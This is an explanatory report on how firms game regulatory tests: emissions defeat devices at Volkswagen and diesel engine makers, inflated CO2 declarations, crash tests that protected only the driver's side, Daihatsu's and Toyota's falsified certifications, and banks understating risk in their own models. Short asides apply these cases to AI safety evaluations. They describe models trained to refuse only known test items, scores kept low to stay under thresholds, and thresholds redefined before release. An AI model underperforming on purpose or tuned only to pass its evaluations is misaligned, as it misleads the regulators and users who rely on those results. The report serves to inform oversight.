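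The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had discovered the problem a year earlier by testing one company's engine. The makers denied breaking the law. Navistar said that settling was the appropriate way "to avoid an argument with the EPA", according to DieselNet. The makers also said that the agency had known about their designs (Transport Topics, *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*). Because they settled, no court decided whether their software was a defeat device or a lawful way of tuning an engine.

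The civil penalty of $83.4 million was the largest under US environmental law at the time, but it came to only about $64 per engine. Makers also had to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, rebuilds, recalls and new testing, and $109.5 million on other projects to reduce pollution. Much of the money they spent after getting caught therefore went to cleaning up the engines, and honest makers would have paid some of that cost anyway.

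The industry already had warnings. General Motors had settled for $45 million in 1995 over devices in 500,000 Cadillacs, and Honda and Ford settled similar cases in June 1998. Cummins, one of the seven engine makers penalized in 1998, agreed in January 2024 to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices in later engines, Claycord reports. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing.

### Volkswagen

The tests that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt to show that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted evidence to show European lawmakers that carmakers could achieve low NOx emissions. American limits were stricter than European ones, so in 2012 the ICCT invited proposals to test diesel cars sold in the United States, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers involved. A team at West Virginia University won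 the contract, which was worth about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Diesel cars were so scarce in the US that the West Virginia University team had to look for them in California. They got three cars from two rental agencies and a private owner, according to WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016). The makers had no chance to prepare these cars, as they could have done with a car they supplied for an official test.

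*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) identifies the cars it tested only as Vehicles A, B and C. The first two were Volkswagens and the third was a BMW X5. The team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes that included highways, city streets and hills. This was an *off-cycle test*, meaning a test under conditions outside the fixed laboratory procedure. Two of the cars also went through the official cycle in a California state laboratory.

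| Car | Official cycle in the laboratory | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | About half the NOx limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | Not part of the laboratory comparison | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

The team started its road tests with warm engines, so the extra NOx that engines usually emit when cold could not explain the excess. Vehicle B also averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, although it met the limit when cruising on flat roads. The BMW's good results made it less likely that road driving in general was to blame. But the BMW also had high emissions on hills, so a bad result on one road does not prove that a car contains illegal software.

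Thompson and colleagues found a large discrepancy but did not establish its cause. They accused no one and limited their conclusions to the three cars. EPA staff attended a public presentation of the findings in 2014, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014*, and federal and Californian regulators then began investigating. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but further Californian tests found that it had not solved the problem.

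On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to Californian officials that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA wrote that month that the company admitted this only after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The road tests helped regulators ask good questions, and Volkswagen had a reason to answer because they could withhold approval.

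Volkswagen eventually admitted manipulating millions of cars worldwide. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the US, mostly on buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Those penalties come to roughly $7,300 for each of the about 590,000 cars involved in the US, more than 100 times the civil penalty per engine in 1998, before adjusting for inflation.

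### Moving the test onto the road

The 1998 settlements required extra tests to make sure that engines contained no new defeat devices, and US regulators later developed emissions limits for trucks in actual use. Makers had to keep emissions under a set limit whenever an engine was running within a defined zone of speed and load. But driving counted only if the engine stayed in the zone for at least 30 seconds, and the rules excluded periods when the engine was working lightly or the exhaust treatment was too cool.

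Because of these exclusions, less than 10% of the data from a typical test counted towards the limit, the EPA reported when it began revising its truck standards in January 2020. The pass rate was 96% in the tests it had ordered for 2014 to 2016. But over all the driving recorded in those tests, NOx emissions averaged 0.5 grams per horsepower-hour, above the limit of 0.3 for the driving that counted. The makers ran these tests themselves, as the EPA's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* shows for 2014.

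Exhaust treatment works poorly when it is cool, so high emissions in slow traffic don't prove that makers designed their trucks to exploit the exclusions. But the rule gave them little reason to fix the problem.

ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 modern diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres, and found that they emitted on average about seven times the European NOx limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. From September 2017, new car models in Europe had to pass a test that covered more ordinary driving, on public roads and with portable instruments measuring emissions. Traffic and hills make the exact speeds unpredictable, so tuning an engine for one fixed speed pattern no longer helps much. The rules at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, and later 1.43 times.

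In 2019, the German Environment Agency reported that the first diesels approved under these rules emitted less than 80 milligrams on average, while earlier cars under the same laboratory limit had emitted several times as much. The comparison is imperfect because the cars and routes differed, and the Volkswagen scandal had made cheating riskier in the meantime. But the laboratory limit had not changed, so the road test is a likely reason for much of the improvement. The road test covers only certain temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a car that passes may emit more outside those conditions.

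### A better laboratory cycle, and a reason to score badly

For CO2, the EU kept laboratory testing but in 2017 introduced the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a more realistic driving cycle and tighter rules. In the German drivers' reports, the gap fell from its peak of about 37% to about 8% for the first cars tested under the new procedure. It has since risen to between 11% and 12% for cars registered from 2021 to 2023.

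The changeover also gave makers a reason to inflate their emissions scores on the new test. They still had to meet their 2020 and 2021 targets on the old test, but the European Commission had proposed cuts for 2025 and 2030 of 15% and 30% from each maker's 2021 emissions on the new one. A higher 2021 score on the new test would therefore make the later targets easier to meet. The German research institute Oeko-Institut had described the problem in October 2017, and its *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* (2018) called it a "huge incentive" that the Commission had created unintentionally.

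In July 2018, the European Commission accused carmakers of inflating their CO2 emissions on the new test to skew carbon targets. Its scientists had examined 114 sets of test data and found that makers declared CO2 values on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones, and as much as 13% higher for some models (Müller, 2018, *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*). The Commission also saw "some evidence" that makers were setting up cars differently for the old and new tests. *EC say car makers are manipulating tests to save investments* (Wheels Within Wales) lists some of the methods: switching off the system that stops the engine at red lights, changing the gear-shift pattern and starting with a depleted battery.

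*Documents reveal*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, gives the example of a car that emits 100 grams per kilometre in a proper test. Unfavourable settings raise the measurement to 105, and the maker then declares about 110. A 15% cut from 110 leaves a target of 93.5, so the car's real emissions need to fall by only 6.5%.

The makers denied inflating their emissions figures. Germany's industry association said that reporting higher emissions "would be counterproductive", Volkswagen ruled out any artificial increase in its brands' figures, and the French group PSA said it had not cheated. A cautious maker might also declare a value above its measurement to allow for differences between individual cars. Using different settings on the two tests is harder to explain innocently, but the Commission was more tentative about this.

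The European Commission's remedy was to base future targets on measured values rather than declared ones. In December 2018, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2042* required makers to report the values they had measured for cars registered in 2020. This appears to have worked. The European Environment Agency converts the 2020–2024 target into about 115.1 grams per kilometre on the new test, but the reference point for later targets is 110.1, according to the Council of the EU. The difference is 4.5%, the same as the average inflation the scientists had found. A 15% cut from 110.1 gives the current target of 93.6 grams, whereas the same cut from 115.1 would have given 97.8. Using measured values does not undo any inflation that came from the settings of the test car.

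### Fuel meters in every new car

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records fuel use and distance. Garages and makers collect the data, and since 2023 inspectors have also done so if the owner agrees. The makers' association ACEA had objected to an ICCT study based on drivers' reports, arguing that only the on-board data were official, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The on-board data showed a larger gap between actual and official emissions than the drivers' reports had. Díaz and colleagues calculated how far the CO2 emissions of about 7.8 million cars exceeded the official figures.

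| Year of registration | Petrol | Diesel | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17.8% | 17.5% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18.2% | 18.5% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19.4% | 18.5% | 401% |

The petrol and diesel columns include hybrids that drivers can't plug in. The 2023 figures are the least certain, because the sample covers only about 13% of that year's new cars with engines, compared with 42% for 2021. A gap of 18% or 19% is well below the 55% that Reynaert and Sallee found for 2014 models, though the two groups of drivers differ. Some of the remaining gap comes from cold weather, fast driving and air conditioning rather than gaming.

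Even a slowly growing gap between official and actual emissions can cancel out most of a small improvement. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that actual emissions fell by only 15%. Almost all of the actual reduction came from electric cars. Excluding them, official emissions fell by 16% and actual emissions by 1%.

Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a rechargeable battery or an engine, show the largest gap between official and road emissions. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that those registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in the official figures. Ordinary cars with engines averaged 169 grams on the road, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less.

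Most of this gap comes from an assumption in the official calculation. The laboratory measures emissions in battery mode and in engine mode, and then combines them:

$$\text{official CO}_2 = u \times \text{battery mode} + (1-u) \times \text{engine mode}$$

The *utility factor*, $u$, is the share of driving that the rules assume owners do on electricity. *Good on Paper*, a pseudonymous analysis by LeRaffl (2026), gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams on petrol. Its official figure is 40 grams if $u$ is 75% and 120 grams if $u$ is 25%. A maker above its EU target pays €95 per gram for every car it registers, so the 80-gram difference can save it €7,600 on each plug-in hybrid it sells.

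Makers of plug-in hybrids can benefit without tampering with a test, because regulators chose an optimistic value for $u$, the assumed share of driving done on electricity, and many owners rarely plug in their cars. A safety test that counts an AI model's refusals similarly depends on users not getting around them.

The on-board data clearly show the error, but regulators have been slow to act on it. The EU scheduled two corrections to the utility factor, one from 2025 and one from 2027. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that carmakers want the 2027 correction cancelled. According to LeRaffl, on 28 November 2026, one day before a stricter rule was due to apply to newly approved models, the Commission proposed keeping the old calculation until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. A committee is due to vote on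 the proposal on 8 December.

For other cars, the meters do not yet affect what a maker owes. Under EU law, the Commission is to consider adjusting each maker's results from 2030 if the gap grows. Díaz and colleagues argue that the data would allow the Commission to start these adjustments in 2027.

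## What did crash tests miss when makers designed for them?

A carmaker that wants a better crash-test score usually has to build a stronger car. But it may strengthen only the parts the test examines, and people sitting elsewhere in the car may gain nothing.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation funded by insurers, has published crash ratings since 1995. Carmakers can sell a car with a poor rating, but they want high scores because good ratings help sales. An AI developer near a threshold that triggers costly obligations has a reason to want a low score instead. Crash ratings are therefore weak evidence of how developers respond to the incentive to stay below a threshold, but they show how makers respond when they know the exact test conditions.

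### How IIHS produces a rating

IIHS's first test crashed 40% of a car's front into a barrier. By 2012 nearly all cars did well in it, so IIHS added a harder test in which only 25% of the front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. An impact there often misses the main beams that absorb energy. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that engineers measure how far the structure pushes into the cabin, take readings from a dummy in the driver's seat, and judge how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. They rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

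At first, about 10% of cars earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. Most often they strengthened the frame around the occupants by changing its material or making it a few millimetres thicker, which they can do on only one side of the car.

### The side that nobody tested

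To find out whether passengers had benefited too, IIHS ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small sport utility vehicles (SUVs) with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, performed well enough for a good rating. Three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

In the passenger-side test, the cabin of the Toyota RAV4, which did worst, caved in by up to 13 inches more than in the driver-side test, and its door opened. For the Nissan Rogue, the difference was 10 inches. Only these two vehicles looked different on each side when engineers removed the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their cabins also caved in substantially more on the passenger side, so an inspection would not have revealed the problem.

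Some asymmetry between the driver's and passenger's sides would exist without the test, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. The small differences in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V could have been due to chance. IIHS had also encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car has a driver but not always a passenger.

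A further check makes it more likely that the test conditions had influenced the designs. IIHS ran the older 40% test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the right-hand side of the car, so makers of global models have to prepare both sides for it. Only IIHS ran the 25% test, and nobody had been running it on the right side, where the RAV4 did badly.

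Strengthening the driver's side gave drivers real protection, so it was not gaming. But anyone who assumed the rating also covered the passenger would have been misled. A developer could produce a similar gap in an AI model by only training it to refuse the kinds of dangerous requests found in a known test.

### Rating both sides

IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its higher 2018 award. None of the midsize cars in the first round had a marginal or poor structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). Other vehicles did worse, including the Ford Explorer, which rated poor and whose structure intruded by 15 inches, according to FenderBender's *Crash Tests Reveal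 Range of Problems for Midsize SUVs*.

By March 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. The new rating is the most likely reason, since no other organisation had been running the test. IIHS merged the two results into a single rating in 2024.

### A dummy in the back seat

The original 40% test had only one dummy, in the driver's seat. To do well in it, makers developed better airbags and seat belts but often fitted them only in the front. IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* reports that in vehicles from model year 2007 onward, belted people in the back face a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in front. This gap arose because the front became safer, not because the back became more dangerous.

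In 2022, IIHS added a second dummy behind the driver, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child. Of the first 15 small SUVs tested, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor, according to Motor1's *Two Small SUVs Earn Good Crash Ratings For Rear Passengers*. Of 13 midsize SUVs, four were rated good, three marginal and six poor. Across both groups, 21 of the 28 vehicles were rated marginal or poor.

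IIHS (2025) reported that around 60% of the 2025 models tested by March 2025 were rated good or acceptable. That group included other kinds of vehicle, so following the same models gives a fairer comparison. At least eight of the 21 that did badly, or 38%, have since won an award that requires a good or acceptable result in the new test. They appear in the award lists that IIHS published in March 2025, December 2025 and March 2026. The share that reached good or acceptable may be higher, since a car with a safe back seat can still miss an award because of its headlights. Some of the eight may be complete redesigns under an old name.

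The Hyundai Sonata received the lowest rating in 2023 entirely because of its back seat. According to NPR's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be*, Hyundai then added safety technology to the back seat, and the Sonata won the higher award in 2026. No minivan won an award in 2025 or 2026, although makers market minivans to families.

The new test's scoring was also flawed at first, because it gave cars an artificial benefit if the shoulder belt sat high on the dummy. When IIHS corrected this about a year later, five vehicles' ratings rose and eight fell. IIHS had started with simpler scoring so that makers would begin improving their cars sooner, and it had warned them of the change.

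### Did better ratings save lives?

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared driver deaths in frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of cars rated good in the driver-side small overlap test were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though the 5% figure was not statistically significant.

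Crash records do not show which frontal crashes were corner crashes like those in the test, so these figures cover all frontal crashes. IIHS had earlier found that corner crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in the 40% test. If the same share applied here and the rating made no difference in other crashes, a 12% overall reduction in deaths would mean about 48% fewer deaths in corner crashes.

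The evidence is stronger for side crashes. *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (IIHS, 2011) reports that drivers of good-rated cars were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, even though all the cars had side airbags. Results for the original 40% frontal offset test were less consistent. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) reports a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated vehicles, but not in every group of vehicles.

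Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had never risen. Let $D$ be the deaths in a year, $E$ the proportion by which a good rating lowers the death rate, and $g_0$ and $g$ the shares of vehicles rated good at the start and in that year. Then

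$$\text{lives saved} = \frac{D\,E\,(g-g_0)}{1-E\,g}$$

The denominator is needed because $D$ is already lower than it would be if no car had a good rating. With 1,000 deaths, an $E$ of 20% and a rise in good ratings from 10% to 60%, the formula gives about 114 lives. The results for 1999 to 2024 were as follows.

| Test | Lives saved | $E$, belted | $E$, unbelted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% front | 24,920 | 19% | 44% |
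| 25% front, driver's side | 3,592 | 20% | 25% |
| 25% front, passenger's side | 185 | 3% | 16% |
| Side | 18,224 | 47% | 58% |
| Roof strength | 1,432 | 19% | 36% |

These estimates do not adjust for drivers' ages or vehicle weight, and they include the effects of improvements that makers might have made without the tests. All three researchers also work for IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its ratings save lives. For most of the tests, however, their values of $E$ are close to those in earlier studies that did adjust for such differences in drivers and vehicles.

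No such study exists for the passenger-side test, and its estimated benefit is tiny. This may be partly because the estimate includes driver deaths, which a stronger passenger side would hardly prevent, and covers all kinds of frontal crashes. Extending the rating to the passenger side clearly changed how makers built cars, but the evidence that it saved many lives is still weak. IIHS does not yet have enough years of data to estimate the benefit of the new back-seat test.

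IIHS can also make an existing test harder. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that the tests' measurements still predicted driver deaths, even though at least 75% of the vehicles were already in the good range on most measures. Having the pillar between the front and rear doors intrude 10 centimetres less was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. A maker that stops improving its vehicles once they reach the top rating may therefore leave drivers much less protected than they could be. In 2021, IIHS introduced a side test with 82% more crash energy, according to its overview of the ratings (2025).

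### Daihatsu's special test cars

Even a well-designed crash test gives little assurance if the car tested differs from the cars on sale. Japan requires makers to get a model approved before they mass-produce it, and they run many of the tests themselves. In April 2023 Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, admitted cheating in side-collision tests of models for foreign markets. Its staff had cut notches into the back of the test cars' plastic door lining so that it would break without leaving sharp edges, but the cars sold to customers had no such notches.

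Daihatsu's Independent Third-Party Committee then found 174 more irregularities, the earliest from 1989, according to its *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023). Staff had made false statements in test records in 143 cases, improperly modified or adjusted cars or equipment in 28, and manipulated the original data in three. The irregularities affected 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023).

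In some side-collision tests in 2014 and 2015, staff used a timer to fire the airbags because Daihatsu had not yet developed the electronic unit that would detect a crash. These tests could show how well an inflated airbag protected a dummy, but not whether the car would have inflated it in time.

The committee described the staff involved as ordinary employees under extreme pressure. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly, and its schedules left no time for problems. Certification came last, so every earlier delay reduced the time left for it. Crash tests destroy cars, and the company limited how many it provided to save money. Staff were under "intense pressure to pass crash tests on their first attempt", according to AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*.

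From 2013, the same department ran many of the crash tests, wrote up the results and prepared the official documents, so people outside it were unlikely to notice a false entry. With very few exceptions, the committee found no involvement above group leader. But it blamed executives most, for speeding up development without doing anything to prevent cheating.

Many of the staff thought their cars were safe and cheated to avoid a delay. An AI developer's staff could face the same temptation shortly before a release, even if they expected their model to stay below a threshold in a proper test.

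The staff were not always right about safety. Daihatsu reported 142 of the irregularities to Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), and its own checks confirmed 141 of them as harmless, according to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023). The exception was a possible problem with doors unlocking after a side collision. But the ministry later revoked its approval of three models over especially serious cheating. Those models failed the standard for preventing fuel leaks in a rear collision when government testers examined them, according to a footnote in MLIT's *自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会 とりまとめ* (2024).

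### Tests harsher than the rules required

After the Daihatsu scandal, the ministry ordered 85 companies to check their own certification work. In June, Toyota (2024) described six kinds of irregularity affecting seven models. The company said some of the tests had been harsher than the official ones.

| Test | Official method | What Toyota did | Harsher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's head | Impact at 50 degrees | Impact at 65 degrees | Yes |
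| Fuel leak in a rear collision | Barrier of 1,100 kg | Barrier of 1,800 kg | Yes |
| Frontal collision | Car triggers its own airbags | Timer fired the airbags | Yes for one model |
| Pedestrian's head and legs | Chosen points on the car | Used results from the opposite side | No |
| Luggage hitting the rear seat | New luggage blocks | Old luggage blocks | Not claimed |
| Engine power | Stop and investigate a shortfall | Adjusted the engine controls to reach the target | No |

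Passing a harsher test is reassuring only if the official test could not expose a different weakness. At the same speed, an 1,800 kg barrier has 64% more energy than an 1,100 kg one, so a car that survives the heavier barrier without leaking would very probably survive the lighter one. Firing the airbags with a timer is less reassuring, because it doesn't test whether they fire automatically. Toyota said that it made the collision more severe for the Isis, a minivan, but used the timer on the Crown, a saloon, to make sure the airbags inflated. Toyota Times, the company's own news outlet, counts both as stricter tests. Toyota said it had already verified automatic firing on an existing version of the Crown.

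Toyota reported on 5 July that it had found no more irregularities, but ministry inspectors then found them in seven more models. In a steering-impact test, staff had used a steering wheel other than the selected one and replaced the photographs in the report. In a side-collision test, they had fitted door parts that differed from the production parts. Toyota said none of this had caused safety problems, according to ABC News' *Japan's top automaker Toyota acknowledges more certification cheating and apologizes*.

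Honda reported irregularities in 22 models, Mazda in five, Yamaha in three and Suzuki in one. The ministry's examples from these companies mostly concern noise, engine power and brakes rather than crash protection. In December 2024, its expert panel recommended that the government take cars from production lines and test them after approval. Such checks could expose a specially prepared test car, but they would reveal a weak passenger side only if the test included that side.

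## What happens when banks' own models set their capital?

Large banks have some influence over how their own risk is measured, unlike a car maker, which can prepare a car for a crash test but doesn't write the test. Under international rules, the amount of capital a large bank must hold depends partly on the results of its *internal model*, which is the bank's own statistical model of its risks.

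### The capital ratio

A bank's *capital* is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators compare it with the bank's *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which safe loans count for less than their face value:

$$\text{capital ratio} = \frac{\text{capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}$$

A bank with $8 of capital and $100 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8%. If a new model cuts the risk-weighted assets to $80, the ratio rises to 10%, though the bank has raised no capital and its loans are the same. If the minimum is 8%, the bank now needs only $6.40 of capital. It can pay the other $1.60 to shareholders or use it to support $20 of extra risk-weighted assets.

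Any reduction in measured risk frees some capital, so even a bank far above the minimum requirement gains a little from a low risk estimate. A bank close to the minimum gains more, because it would otherwise have to raise money or lend less.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, at first sorted assets into a few broad categories with fixed weights. Its second agreement, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007 and let banks use their own models instead. The main input for a company loan is the *probability of default*, the chance that the borrower will fail to pay within a year.

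Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's loan register to study this. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted internal models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans whose capital requirements depended on the bank's own estimates and others with fixed weights. The banks estimated default probabilities for both groups, but a low estimate reduced the capital requirement only for the first group. The averages for 2008 to 2012 were as follows.

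| | Model sets the capital | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate saved them capital and slightly overestimated them elsewhere. The pattern held every year, through a recession and a recovery, so an unexpected downturn can't explain it.

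The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new system. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, correcting an error of that size would raise the required capital from €5.19 to about €6 per €100 of unsecured loan.

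The bias was also larger where it saved banks more capital. The Basel formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in their estimated risk saves a lot of capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the riskiest quarter, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the estimates. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

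Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and the details suggest something subtler than altering figures. Risk estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when their loans moved to the new system. Supervisors would have noticed such a drop. But banks underestimated risk more for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. One possible reason is that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, which supervisors could not easily check.

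Banks charged the same company higher interest rates when the loan was under the new system. If they had really thought the company was safer, they should have charged it less, so this is the best evidence that they knew the risk was higher than they reported. It counts against a more innocent explanation for the low risk estimates, which is that banks compete for borrowers and the bank whose model is too optimistic about a company is the most likely to win its business. The register would then contain many overoptimistic estimates made in good faith. However, the evidence on interest rates comes from a much smaller sample, and the researchers had to infer the rates from repayment schedules and company accounts.

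### American banks that shared a loan

Plosser and Santos (2014) made a similar comparison in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, using large American loans that several banks had funded together. US supervisors collect each bank's risk estimates for these loans. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan.

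Low-capital and high-capital banks' estimates of default probability could differ by as much as one percentage point, which is more than the median estimate of 0.7%. Plosser and Santos calculated that this difference could change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by 33%. Slides with the same title as their paper give 20% as the largest reduction, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

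Plosser and Santos tested whether banks with little capital produce low risk estimates because they are less cautious than other banks and believe those estimates. They followed each bank over time, which removes any lasting difference in attitude, and the link with capital remained. It was also stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well. If these banks had only been more optimistic, their estimates should still have matched those rates. The main result also appears in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

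The American and German results differ in one respect. Plosser and Santos found a stronger link with capital for riskier borrowers, whereas the German banks underestimated risk most for the safest ones. Both teams attribute their result to the shape of the Basel formula. A small cut in the risk estimate saves more capital on a safe loan, so a bank needs a larger cut to save the same amount on a risky one. Since the formula can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence of motive by itself. The comparisons between banks that lent to the same company are more persuasive.

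### Losses that exceeded the forecast

Banks also hold capital against trading losses. They usually measure this risk by *value at risk*, the loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1 in 100. Anyone with a bank's daily results can count how often its losses exceeded that figure.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its daily losses exceeded its own risk estimate substantially more often in the following quarter. In an early draft, they reported three times as many such days after a fall of one standard deviation. The data cover banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

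Excess losses have two possible sources, which Begley and colleagues separate roughly like this:

$$\text{actual risk} - \text{reported risk} = \text{model error} + \text{deliberate understatement}$$

Model error is another serious explanation for understated risk, because turbulent markets can both reduce a bank's capital and make its model out of date. To isolate the incentive, the researchers used a jump in the Basel rules that makes understatement more profitable for some banks than for others, and found further support for the idea that banks understate risk to save capital. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) concludes that banks' own risk figures are least informative when accuracy matters most, because the problem was worst when the whole financial system was under strain.

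### JPMorgan's new model in January 2012

These studies infer motives from statistics, but a case at JPMorgan Chase is documented in emails and internal records. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published them in its 2013 report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested its surplus deposits and held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In December 2011, the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The office kept its risky positions and bought more derivatives meant to offset them. In mid-January it exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over a separate limit. Senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit.

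At the end of January, the office adopted a new model that cut its measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio was no safer, but the office was back under its limit and had room to trade more. The bank returned to the old model in May, and the portfolio's losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

JPMorgan had a respectable case for a new model. Staff had begun work on it in 2011 because they believed the old one overstated risk, and a review group separate from the traders approved it. But the bank's internal investigation, also published in 2013, found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which would halve the result. The investigators thought this error had probably lowered the measured risk, though it may not account for the whole drop.

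Staff pressed the reviewers to finish while the office was over its limit, and the bank's investigators found some evidence that the reviewers hurried and may have missed flaws because of it. Even a perfect new model would have required a new limit, because the bank had set the $95 million limit using the old model. If the new model gave half the reading for the same positions, an equally strict limit would have been about $48 million. Keeping the limit at $95 million therefore doubled the risk that the office could take.

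A bank could run its old and new models side by side for some months and count the higher figure during that period. This would let it adopt a better model without benefiting from the timing of the change. The same precaution would suit an AI developer that redefines a threshold shortly before a model reaches it. JPMorgan had set the limit itself, so the case shows how a model change can end a breach, but not that the bank misled a regulator about its required capital.

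### Comparing forecasts with losses

Regulators can compare a model's forecasts with what happened, a check called *backtesting*. According to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), understating trading risk lowers a bank's capital requirement now but exposes it to a penalty later if losses reveal the understatement.

The penalty for underreporting risk may be too small to deter it. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, a bank multiplied its reported risk by 3 to calculate its capital requirement. Its daily losses were supposed to exceed the reported figure on only 1 trading day in 100. The multiplier rose to 3.4 if they exceeded it on five of the last 250 trading days, and to 4 if they did so on ten or more. Suppose a bank reports its risk 12% too low. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed the reported figure about twice as often as they should. The bank still has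 a 44% chance of having no more than four such days in a year and avoiding a penalty. With exactly five, it must hold 0.88 × 3.4, or about 3, times its true risk, the same as an honest bank holds without a penalty. An honest bank has an 11% chance of having at least five such days by chance.

For loans the check is much slower, because defaults are rare. In the safest quarter of the German loans, the estimated default probability averaged 0.06% and the true one 0.53%. If defaults are independent, a bank with 200 such loans has a 35% chance of seeing none default in a given year, which would make the model look accurate. The problem is worse for tests of dangerous AI abilities, because it would be unacceptable to wait for enough disasters to check the forecast.

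### Common portfolios and supervisors' approval

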